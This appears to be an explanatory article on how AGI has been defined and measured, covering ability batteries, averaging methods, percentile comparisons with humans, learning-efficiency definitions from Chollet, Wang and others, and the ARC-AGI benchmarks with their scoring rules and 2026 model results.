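| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
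| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
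| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. It could summarize a novel pasted into its input, but it could not remember one that a user had shown it the week before. Developers usually compensate with methods such as putting a whole history into the model's input or letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and don't scale to work that builds up over weeks. Whether such methods should count as memory is part of the wider dispute about continual learning, meaning learning that persists between sessions.

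Mathematics counts for at most ten points, and GPT-5 already had all ten, so a later model that solved a famous open problem would gain no points for it. This limit is reasonable for a definition based on a well-educated adult, who can't solve such problems. It also explains how a year of extraordinary results in mathematics could leave a system's score almost unchanged.

There seems to be no later official scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues list only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, still used the published scores. The 57% is therefore the score of a model from 2025. In principle anyone could score a newer model, because the battery describes kinds of task rather than fixing the questions. Graders can choose new questions and rephrase old ones, which makes it harder for companies to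 train their models on the answers. But two graders may give the same model different scores.

Dividing the areas differently would also change the total. Psychologists' list of 16 abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but the battery counts them as two. If they were merged and the resulting nine areas had equal weight, GPT-5's score would rise to about 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable.

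A more serious problem is that "A Definition of AGI" reports no human scores. It says that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the areas, not merely someone with a college degree. The sample questions cover calculus, Iran's Guardian Council, the poses of classical statues and detecting wrong notes. Many well-educated adults would lose points on these, and a blind adult would lose most of the points for visual processing. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore compares it with an ideal, and nobody knows how far below 100% a typical graduate would score.

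Tests designed for humans can also mislead when given to machines. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in work for the OECD, points out that the designers of these tests wanted to tell people apart and took for granted the abilities all people share. An IQ test doesn't check whether a candidate will remember the examiner after lunch, because nearly everyone will. It may ask for a string of digits backwards, because people differ at this and those who do it well tend to be good at other things. For a computer program, reversing digits is trivial and predicts almost nothing about its other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by adding tasks that almost everyone finds easy, and GPT-5 did worst on those tasks.

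### What an average can hide

Because the battery adds up its ten areas, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Three invented systems, marked out of 100 on four abilities, illustrate the effect:

| System | Reading | Arithmetic | Planning | Memory | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 75 | 55 | 10 |
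| C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

All three have the same mean, although C can't remember anything. The minimum is the lowest score. The geometric mean of *n* scores is the *n*th root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero, while a low score such as B's lowers it without making it zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total can hide a serious gap. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would in effect have amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

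Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, went further and recalculated the scores using a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. As *p* falls further, the lowest scores count for more, and in the limit only the minimum counts. Fourati averaged the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which lowered GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (the figure he used) to 24%.

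These numbers depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A hundredth would have given about 39%. No experiment can distinguish a memory score of 0.0001% from one of 1%, so the precise values mean little. His qualitative point is stronger. He considered a system identical to GPT-5 except for a memory score of 30%. The ordinary mean would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would more than triple, to roughly 55%. If memory is holding the other abilities back, the geometric mean is a better guide to where improvement would help.

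The choice of average doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. They reserve the term for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every area under any average. But averaging can make a lopsided system look closer to AGI than it is.

The strictest rules also have a problem, because some people score near zero in at least one area. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on an IQ test. A rule that counts only the weakest ability would rate his intelligence, and that of a blind professor, at close to zero. A sensible rule would have to distinguish abilities that general intelligence requires from those that are merely useful, which a list of ten equally weighted areas doesn't do.

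### Percentiles instead of a single score

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included Legg and Morris proposed another list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the others.

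This proposal's main advance is a method for setting the human level. A large sample of adults would do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. The sample would be representative of the population, except that everyone in it would have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. For each faculty, the machine's score would be the percentage of people it outperforms. This provides the human comparison that the battery from Hendrycks and colleagues lacks, and nobody has to decide in advance what a perfect score would require.

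Burnell and colleagues don't combine a system's ten results, and in practice their approach is close to judging it by the lowest one. If a system falls below the human median on even one faculty, they consider that a significant weakness that will probably cause it trouble in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. One that reached the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, although they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

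This scheme treats learning as one of ten faculties. It includes forming new concepts, learning from rewards, copying a demonstration, improving with practice and picking up a language. Burnell and colleagues separate it from memory, so failing to take in a correction is a learning problem, while forgetting it by the next day is a memory problem. A system that learned very slowly but started out knowing nearly everything might score low on learning and high on the other nine faculties.

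The scheme can't yet be used to judge whether a system has reached the human level. The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues present are hypothetical, and they say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Many of the better benchmarks are also public, so models may have been trained on the questions. DeepMind is working with academics on private replacements.

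### Which people, which tasks and how much help

Aguilera Briones observes that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or how much access and effort each side is allowed. These choices can determine whether a system meets the definition before anyone tests it.

The human level depends partly on which people the model is compared with. GDPval compares a model's legal brief with one by an experienced professional. A model that loses to most lawyers might win almost every time against a randomly chosen adult. Both comparisons are valid, but the first tests whether the model could replace a lawyer and the second tests whether it knows more law than most people.

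A rival to GDPval shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (*GDPx*, 2026) think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP or from a list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make good use of the most capable models. Their benchmark therefore covers eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. On GDPval, a much older model had already done about as well as people at government work, which GDPx omits. The two results aren't directly comparable, but both benchmarks are meant to cover valuable work, and they give very different impressions of how close machines are to meeting the charter's definition.

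Rules about what help to allow are harder to settle. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval in which models can browse the web and type commands into a computer. That seems fair, since office workers can do the same. Artificial Analysis then ranks the models by comparing their outputs in pairs. This ranking shows which models are better than others, but it can't show how they compare with professionals unless professionals' work is ranked too.

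Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a model looks up the date of a battle, the question no longer measures its memory for history. They would still test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because people will use the whole system and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Giving the human participants the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model.

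### Would most people fail?

By one simple criterion, a machine is an AGI if it can do more than half of all the jobs that people do. No person can do that many, so a machine with exactly the abilities of an ordinary adult would not qualify. Most people, including most novelists, also couldn't write a bestseller on demand. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a test that nearly all of them would fail must measure something more.

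The definitions from psychology face a milder version of this objection. Suppose AGI required a score above the human median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties. If scores on the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard, since 0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to one in eleven. Even a standard that sounds like "average at everything" would then exclude about 90% of people.

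Defenders of the economic definitions can reply that they want to know when machines could transform the economy, so the right comparison is with the whole workforce, not one person's mind. That is a good reason to use the measure, but a weaker reason to call what it measures AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, and point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

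The other reply is that a person can't do half of all jobs today but might be able to learn them. One defender of this view guessed that about three weeks of training per job would be enough for more than half, given a command of the necessary languages, because so many people work as cashiers, as office administrators or on assembly lines. That may be right if one counts workers, but it is much less plausible if one counts occupations, since surgery and cashiering then carry equal weight. MIRI similarly defended the employment test, suggesting that many unusually able people could pass nearly all the vocational exams if they had a lifetime to train for each. It argued that a machine with general intelligence could train itself far faster.

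This reply lets ordinary people pass by testing what they could learn to do instead of what they can already do. By the original criterion, a machine that can do 60% of all jobs but can never learn another has general intelligence, while a woman who has only ever driven a bus but could learn most jobs within a few months doesn't. Once potential counts, she qualifies easily, and the machine's list of jobs shows only what its developers have already taught it. Nilsson seems to have had some sympathy with this view. In the 2005 article that introduced the employment test, he argued against building a special-purpose system for each job and in favor of "educable" ones that could be taught any of them. To test for that, an employer would have to give the machine and the bus driver the same few weeks of training in a job that was new to both.

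## What does it mean to define AGI by learning speed?

Defining AGI by learning speed would mean judging the machine and the bus driver by how much they gained from their few weeks of training, and giving little or no credit for what either could do beforehand.

### Why skill can mislead

The idea is old. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) quotes the AI researcher Roger Schank, who said that intelligence means "getting better over time", and Peter Voss, who helped to choose the name AGI and emphasized the ability to learn anything. In 2019 Chollet explained why skill is a poor measure of the ability to learn, and proposed a formula for measuring that ability directly.

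Chollet mainly argues that developers can give a program skill by supplying training data or by building in their own knowledge. OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of games against itself, but could play only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Deep Blue's engineers, by contrast, wrote much of its chess knowledge into the program. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded to run tests of learning, says that unlimited data or built-in knowledge can hide how well a system generalizes.

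Skill is a better guide to learning speed in people than in machines because people have limited time to practice. If two students have taken the same one-year course, the one with the higher mark probably learned faster. We can't infer much about how fast a machine learned from its mark unless we know how much practice and help it had.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to go beyond that experience. In symbols:

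I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G ÷ (P + E)]

The scope is the range of tasks, and a system's intelligence score is always relative to a scope. For human-like general intelligence, the scope would be the tasks that people can learn. For each task, θ is the skill level the system has to reach, and ω is a weight for the value of that skill. C is a curriculum, a particular course of practice, and p(C) is the probability that the system receives it. The sum covers all the curricula that would bring the system to skill level θ.

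The other three quantities depend on the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that can play an unfamiliar card game well enough is 1,000 bits long.

- **Generalization difficulty (G)** is how far the test differs from the practice. Take the shortest program that does as well as possible in the practice games. If it would need another 600 bits to play well enough in the test, G is 0.6. If it would already do well enough, G is zero.
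- **Priors (P)** are what the system knows before it starts. If its initial knowledge supplies 100 of the 1,000 bits, P is 0.1.
- **Experience (E)** is the useful new information it gets from practice. If the practice games supply 300 bits, E is 0.3. Seeing the same game again adds nothing if the system has already learned all it can from it.

The table compares three invented systems that all play the card game at the required level of 80%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the game is the only task, its weight is 1 and each system has only one possible curriculum.

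| System | Preparation | G | P | E | 0.8 × G ÷ (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Practiced every position in the test | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Y | 20 practice games, plus strategy written in by its developers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Z | The same 20 games, with only a basic idea of cards and turns | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The three systems would score the same on an ordinary benchmark. On Chollet's measure, X shows no intelligence because the test required nothing beyond what it had practiced. Y and Z both had to handle new positions, but Z scores twice as high as Y because it needed half as much information to reach the same level.

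Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that the length of the shortest program, known as Kolmogorov complexity, is incomputable, meaning that no general procedure can find it for every problem. The length also depends on the programming language, since a one-line program in one language may take a hundred lines in another. The formula is therefore best read as a precise statement of what a test should reward, and actual measurement has to use cruder methods.

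Bennett also objects to treating intelligence as a property of software alone. The same program may succeed or fail depending on the hardware that runs it and the environment that determines what counts as success. This resembles the dispute about whether to judge a model with or without its harness.

### The ARC Prize definition

Chollet's formula gives a score but doesn't set a threshold for AGI. ARC Prize turned his idea into a definition of AGI by using people as the standard. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduces the foundation's latest benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A shorter version on the foundation's website requires only that a system match "the learning efficiency of humans".

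A machine that learned new board games as quickly as people do, but could learn nothing else, might satisfy the short version of the definition, read literally. It would clearly fail the longer version, which requires breadth as well as speed.

The longer version is also more demanding than it looks. People almost never acquire perfect pitch unless they start as young children, and few adults could become Olympic gymnasts however long they trained. No individual can acquire every skill that some human can, so if the definition refers to humanity as a whole, every person fails it. Definitions based on doing most jobs have the same problem. It seems more sensible to read it as covering skills that most people could learn, and ARC Prize's own tests fit this reading. Ten members of the public try each task, and the foundation keeps only tasks that at least two of them complete.

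### Fast in what units?

A claim that a machine learns as fast as a person is incomplete unless it specifies the unit used to measure speed. Chollet's formula counts information, but he recognized that one could also count computation, time, energy or risk. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) includes limits on energy, time and memory in its definition of intelligence.

The choice of unit can change whether a machine or a person counts as the faster learner. A professional Dota 2 player might have played for 10,000 hours. OpenAI Five played for 45,000 years, or almost 400 million hours, so measured by hours of play it learned about 40,000 times more slowly. But it learned faster in calendar time, because OpenAI ran a huge number of games at once and completed the training in about ten months, while most professionals take years.

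The same thing could happen in an office. The invented figures below show what a clerk and a machine might each need in order to learn an unfamiliar ordering system.

| Unit | Clerk | Machine | Better learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 5 | 50 | Clerk |
| Actions in the system | 200 | 600 | Clerk |
| Hours | 3 | 0.5 | Machine |
| Energy | 0.06 kWh | 2 kWh | Clerk |
| Money | $75 | $10 | Machine |

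The clerk's energy figure covers only the brain, which it assumes uses about 20 watts, and would be several times higher for the whole body. Computation is a good unit for comparing two machines, but the table leaves it out because estimates of how much computation a brain performs differ by factors of thousands.

The money comparison also depends on how many workers need the skill. Training 1,000 clerks costs about 1,000 times as much as training one, but a company can train one machine and copy it. Spending $10,000 to train a machine would be very expensive if it replaced one clerk, but cheap if its copies replaced 1,000.

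In ARC-AGI-3, the test-taker must work out the rules and goal of a simple game without instructions, and the ARC Prize Foundation counts its moves. The foundation calls this choice of measure "opinionated" and argues that someone who needs fewer moves has used less data and taken fewer risks, and that counting moves penalizes blind trial and error. The measure also works the same way for people and machines. But it includes only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason at great length before each one without harming its score.

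That is a reasonable way to measure how well a system learns from its surroundings. It fits situations where mistakes can do serious damage, such as running a chemical plant, better than those where a machine can practice freely in a simulation. The measure doesn't show whether the machine would be worth using, though ARC Prize's leaderboard lists the cost of each run alongside the score. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, running an advanced model through the whole test can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

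### Wang: adapting with too little knowledge

More than 20 years before Chollet, Pei Wang defined intelligence in terms of learning. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) restates his view that a system is intelligent to the extent that it can adapt to its surroundings despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited speed and memory, and new tasks can arrive at any moment, with deadlines and no advance restriction on what they are about. A doctor in a busy emergency department works under similar conditions.

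For Wang, a system adapts if it tries to, even when the attempt fails. A shopkeeper who stocks more umbrellas after three wet Aprils has adapted sensibly even if the fourth is dry. Wang considers abilities that never change the opposite of intelligence, however impressive they are. A system with such abilities may still perform better than an intelligent one if its surroundings hardly change, because it is usually simpler and more efficient.

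Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a graph to distinguish skill from intelligence. Let S(t) be a system's problem-solving ability at time t. The slope, S′(t), is how fast that ability grows, and Wang considers it closer to what people mean by intelligence. A conventional program has a slope of zero. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off. A system that kept adapting would keep improving at a roughly steady rate.

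Wang points out that IQ was originally a measure of learning speed. It was a child's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100, so a 10-year-old who performed like a typical 12-year-old had an IQ of 120. Because people start life with fairly similar abilities, those who can do more at a given age have usually learned faster. Computer programs have no common starting point, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean faster learning. One program might start with a score of 90 and stay there, while another climbs from zero to 60 in a week.

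Unlike Chollet, Wang doubts that a single number can capture these differences, because two systems may each adapt better than the other in different environments. He accepts that his definition overlaps with Chollet's, but thinks the original ARC puzzles depend too heavily on vision to be a suitable test for his system, which reasons in a formal language.

Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with much of Wang's definition but argue that it leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of either. Their example is a bee, which finds its way using landmarks, the sun's position, the polarization of light and a record of its own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something extremely difficult but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer who writes beautiful symphonies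 but can't reliably get fed or dressed. Crosby and Shevlin would therefore give success at difficult tasks a somewhat larger role.

The bee is a better counterexample than the composer. Most of the bee's navigation system evolved, so Chollet would count it as priors, but many people would still call the bee's behavior intelligent. The composer must have spent years learning to write music, which seems to be narrow learning rather than intelligence without learning.

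### Bennett: an artificial scientist

Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation, but counts energy as well as data. A system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some others too. This avoids weighing one task against another, but it often leaves two systems unranked. If one can learn to cook and drive while the other can learn to drive and sew, neither is more adaptable.

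Bennett defines AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to decide which questions matter, plan and run experiments, work out what causes what, and balance gathering more knowledge against using what it already has. This standard differs from publishing a scientific paper, which is a single product, because it requires the ability to keep investigating things that nobody yet understands.

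Science is a good test of learning because nobody can supply the answers to a new question in advance. But the comparison with a scientist again raises the question of which humans set the standard. Many people learn new jobs, languages and games well without being able to design a useful experiment. Bennett's standard describes an unusually capable learner if it requires the skills of a working scientist, but many more people would qualify if it requires only the ability to acquire them.

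### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, propose keeping the emphasis on learning but dropping the term AGI. They don't regard even human intelligence as general. Their proposed goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and learn useful tasks they can't.

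Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by which tasks count: all tasks, important tasks, tasks humans can do, or important tasks humans can do. They favor definitions based on learning, and would measure progress toward superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

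They say their proposal is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his use of humans as the benchmark. They argue that human performance may be a useful reference early on, but that a machine that learns by playing against itself or exploring a simulation can far exceed it. They also expect specialized systems to do better than a single system that tries to learn everything, and don't want the same AI to predict protein structures and fold laundry.

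They favor learning-based definitions partly because these have an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation, whereas performance-based definitions require an ever-growing list of tests. This advantage seems smaller than they suggest. As Wang observes, any practical test of learning has to use particular problems, and the choice of problems biases the result. A machine may learn card games quickly and carpentry slowly, so somebody still has to decide how many problems of each kind to include.

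A system could also meet the definition of SAI but do terribly on its measure. The definition sets no time limit, so it would include a system that needed 500 years to surpass people at each new task. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, saying that economic value and agreement within society are both possible interpretations. SAI is therefore clearer as a direction for research than as a test that a machine could pass or fail.

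### Can anyone measure priors and experience?

A learning-speed definition is hard to apply if nobody knows what the learner knew beforehand, and companies rarely publish their full training data. ARC Prize found signs of earlier practice when it gave its older puzzles to Google's Gemini 3. The puzzles represent colors as numbers, and the model matched the numbers to the right colors in its reasoning, although its instructions hadn't mentioned the code. This suggests that its training included a good deal of ARC data, but doesn't show how much it had practiced.

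ARC Prize controls prior knowledge instead of trying to measure it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, tasks may depend only on "core knowledge" of objects, simple geometry, basic physics and things that pursue goals. The designers avoid letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Most of the games are private. To check that two games are different, the designers see whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This check is a practical substitute for the program lengths in Chollet's formula.

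These precautions make the comparison fairer but also narrower, because a game that requires almost no prior knowledge is unlike most skills people want to learn. Skills such as nursing or accountancy build on years of earlier learning, so how quickly a system learns the game is only indirect evidence of how quickly it would learn them.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, raises the further problem that learners don't improve at a constant rate. Suppose Ann reaches 90% accuracy in 10 hours and 95% in 100, while Ben reaches 90% in 20 hours and 95% in 40. Ann is the faster learner if the standard is 90%, but Ben is faster if it is 95%. Chollet's formula deals with this by requiring a stated skill level, θ, but it doesn't determine which level is right, so a fair report would give results for several.

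Chen also argues that learning speed conflicts with the ordinary idea of intelligence. Children learn better than adults in many studies, so defining intelligence by learning speed would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. But whether children learn better depends on the skill and on how long the study lasts. In the 1970s, Catherine Snow and Marian Hoefnagel-Höhle followed English speakers learning Dutch in the Netherlands. Teenagers and adults made the fastest progress in the first few months, and children aged three to five did worst. The adults presumably benefited from knowing more to begin with, which is why Chollet takes priors into account.

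Chen also objects that computers can already memorize hundreds of thousands of items far faster than people, so they would count as much more intelligent. This objection works against a definition based on speed alone, but not against Chollet's, which requires generalization, because memorizing answers involves none. Chen takes the definition to assume unlimited data and computing power, but using more data lowers the score in Chollet's formula.

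### What use is a fast learner?

Most people who use AI care about how well it does a task, not how quickly it learned to do it, much as a patient choosing a surgeon cares about how well the operation will go. ARC Prize concedes that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal, but denies that it measures intelligence. That distinction seems fair, so anyone deciding whether to use a machine for a familiar task should look mainly at how well it does that task now.

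Learning speed matters more when the task is new or keeps changing. If one system scores 90 and never improves, while another starts at 40 and gains ten points a week, the second catches up after five weeks. If the job changes every month and both have to start again from a low score, the second will usually be the better choice. Bennett adds that most problems come with little data, and that when two models are trained on the same amount, the more efficient learner will handle unusual cases at least as well. So even users who care only about results may have a reason to care about learning.

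The harder objection is that a fast learner may know nothing. A machine with an extraordinary ability to learn might be unable to read on its first day and could still be an AGI by the ARC Prize definition. People similarly accept that a baby has human intelligence even though it can't yet do a job. But such a machine could exist for some time without having much effect on anyone.

How long that would last again depends on the units. Suppose the machine needed as much experience as a person to become a competent surgeon, perhaps 15,000 hours. If 100 copies could train at the same time and combine what they learned, it would take 150 hours, or less than a week. If the machine had to learn on one patient after another, as a trainee does, it would take years.

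*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a conversation about Chollet's paper, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it. Employers, for example, value a trainee who learns quickly, but they also value a colleague of 30 years who has seen almost every problem before and seldom has to learn anything new. Wang recommends measuring the two qualities separately, and calling the first intelligence and the second skill or expertise. A machine could then score well on either one without being credited with both.

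## Do machines now learn unfamiliar tasks as fast as people?

The ARC series of benchmarks, which Chollet began and ARC Prize now runs, is the main attempt to compare people and machines as learners. The latest benchmark consists of small video games without instructions. In March 2026 the best AI models could hardly play them, but by September one model was completing almost every level in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. This is strong evidence that machines can learn some unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people, at least when the software around the model lets it keep its earlier reasoning.

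### The grid puzzles

Chollet published the first benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the newest benchmark. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing answers doesn't help. Language models did badly until developers had them reason at length before answering.

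ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but more complicated rules that take people about five minutes to work out. ARC Prize holds competitions in which programs must solve hidden puzzles offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Nobody had won an ARC-AGI grand prize before, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

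ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved at least part of it, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* explains. It doesn't mean that any one person has solved every puzzle.

High scores on the grid puzzles are also ambiguous evidence of fast learning. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle may closely resemble one the model has already practiced. ARC Prize believes this has happened with the leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. Narrow programs can also solve some of the puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved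 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 original games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, the ability to click on a cell. The official prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

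In one game, cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player wins by turning and dipping the container in the right order to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen. A new player has to discover that the container turns, that the paint matters and that the pattern is the goal.

The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To check that luck wasn't enough to pass the later levels, the designers had a program make a million random moves and required it to fail every level after the first. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for the competition. The private games are harder and use largely different mechanics, so practicing on the public ones should help only to a limited extent.

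ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. During 90-minute sessions, participants had one attempt at each game and did not know the study was related to AI. A successful attempt typically took about eight minutes.

ARC Prize (2026) announced the benchmark by claiming that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. As with the grid puzzles, the human figure means that at least two people finished each game, but individuals often failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

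### How the scoring works

A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. The paper gives this formula for each level the model completes:

S = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the model took, and *h* is the human baseline. If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, a model that takes 25 actions scores (20 ÷ 25)², or 64%. A model that takes 40 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores 4%. ARC Prize squares the ratio so that trial and error scores very little, and it stops a run at five times the baseline to save money. The cap of 1.15 prevents one very good level from making up for many poor ones. As printed, the formula would allow a level score of 1.15², or about 1.32, but the paper's text and the scoring documentation both give the maximum as 1.15.

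Later levels count for more, with each level weighted by its number, so the weights in a five-level game add up to 15. If a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, scores 64% on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64) ÷ 15, or about 57%. Without finishing the fifth level, it could have scored at most 10/15, or 67%. The overall score is the average over all the games.

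A model could therefore score 63% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in most games and failing completely in the rest, so the score doesn't mean that it won 63% of its games.

At launch, ARC Prize's human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. On April 14, 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap from 1.0 to 1.15, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The version of the paper dated April 20 uses the new rules. ARC Prize made the change partly because one person's lucky guess could set the standard for everyone. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and that choice could rule out the shortest route. The new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

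The word "median" is slightly misleading here because ARC Prize calculates it for each level using only the people who completed that level. In the game that only two people finished, the baseline for the last level is the slower person's result. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, although the charts show human performance as 100%.

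momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that ARC Prize designed the metric to guarantee high scores for people, to punish anything slightly worse and to hide anything better. There is something to this. A machine that takes twice as many moves as a good human player is learning far faster than one that never finishes, but it gets only 25%. The scoring seems defensible as a test of whether a machine has matched people who succeed at these games, but a low score was never good evidence that a model learned worse than an average person.

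### From half a percent to almost everything

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by two newer models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what a button did but not what it was for. They also treated unfamiliar games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

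Models sometimes won a level without figuring out its rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the wrong assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

The table shows how quickly scores rose on the private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

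| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
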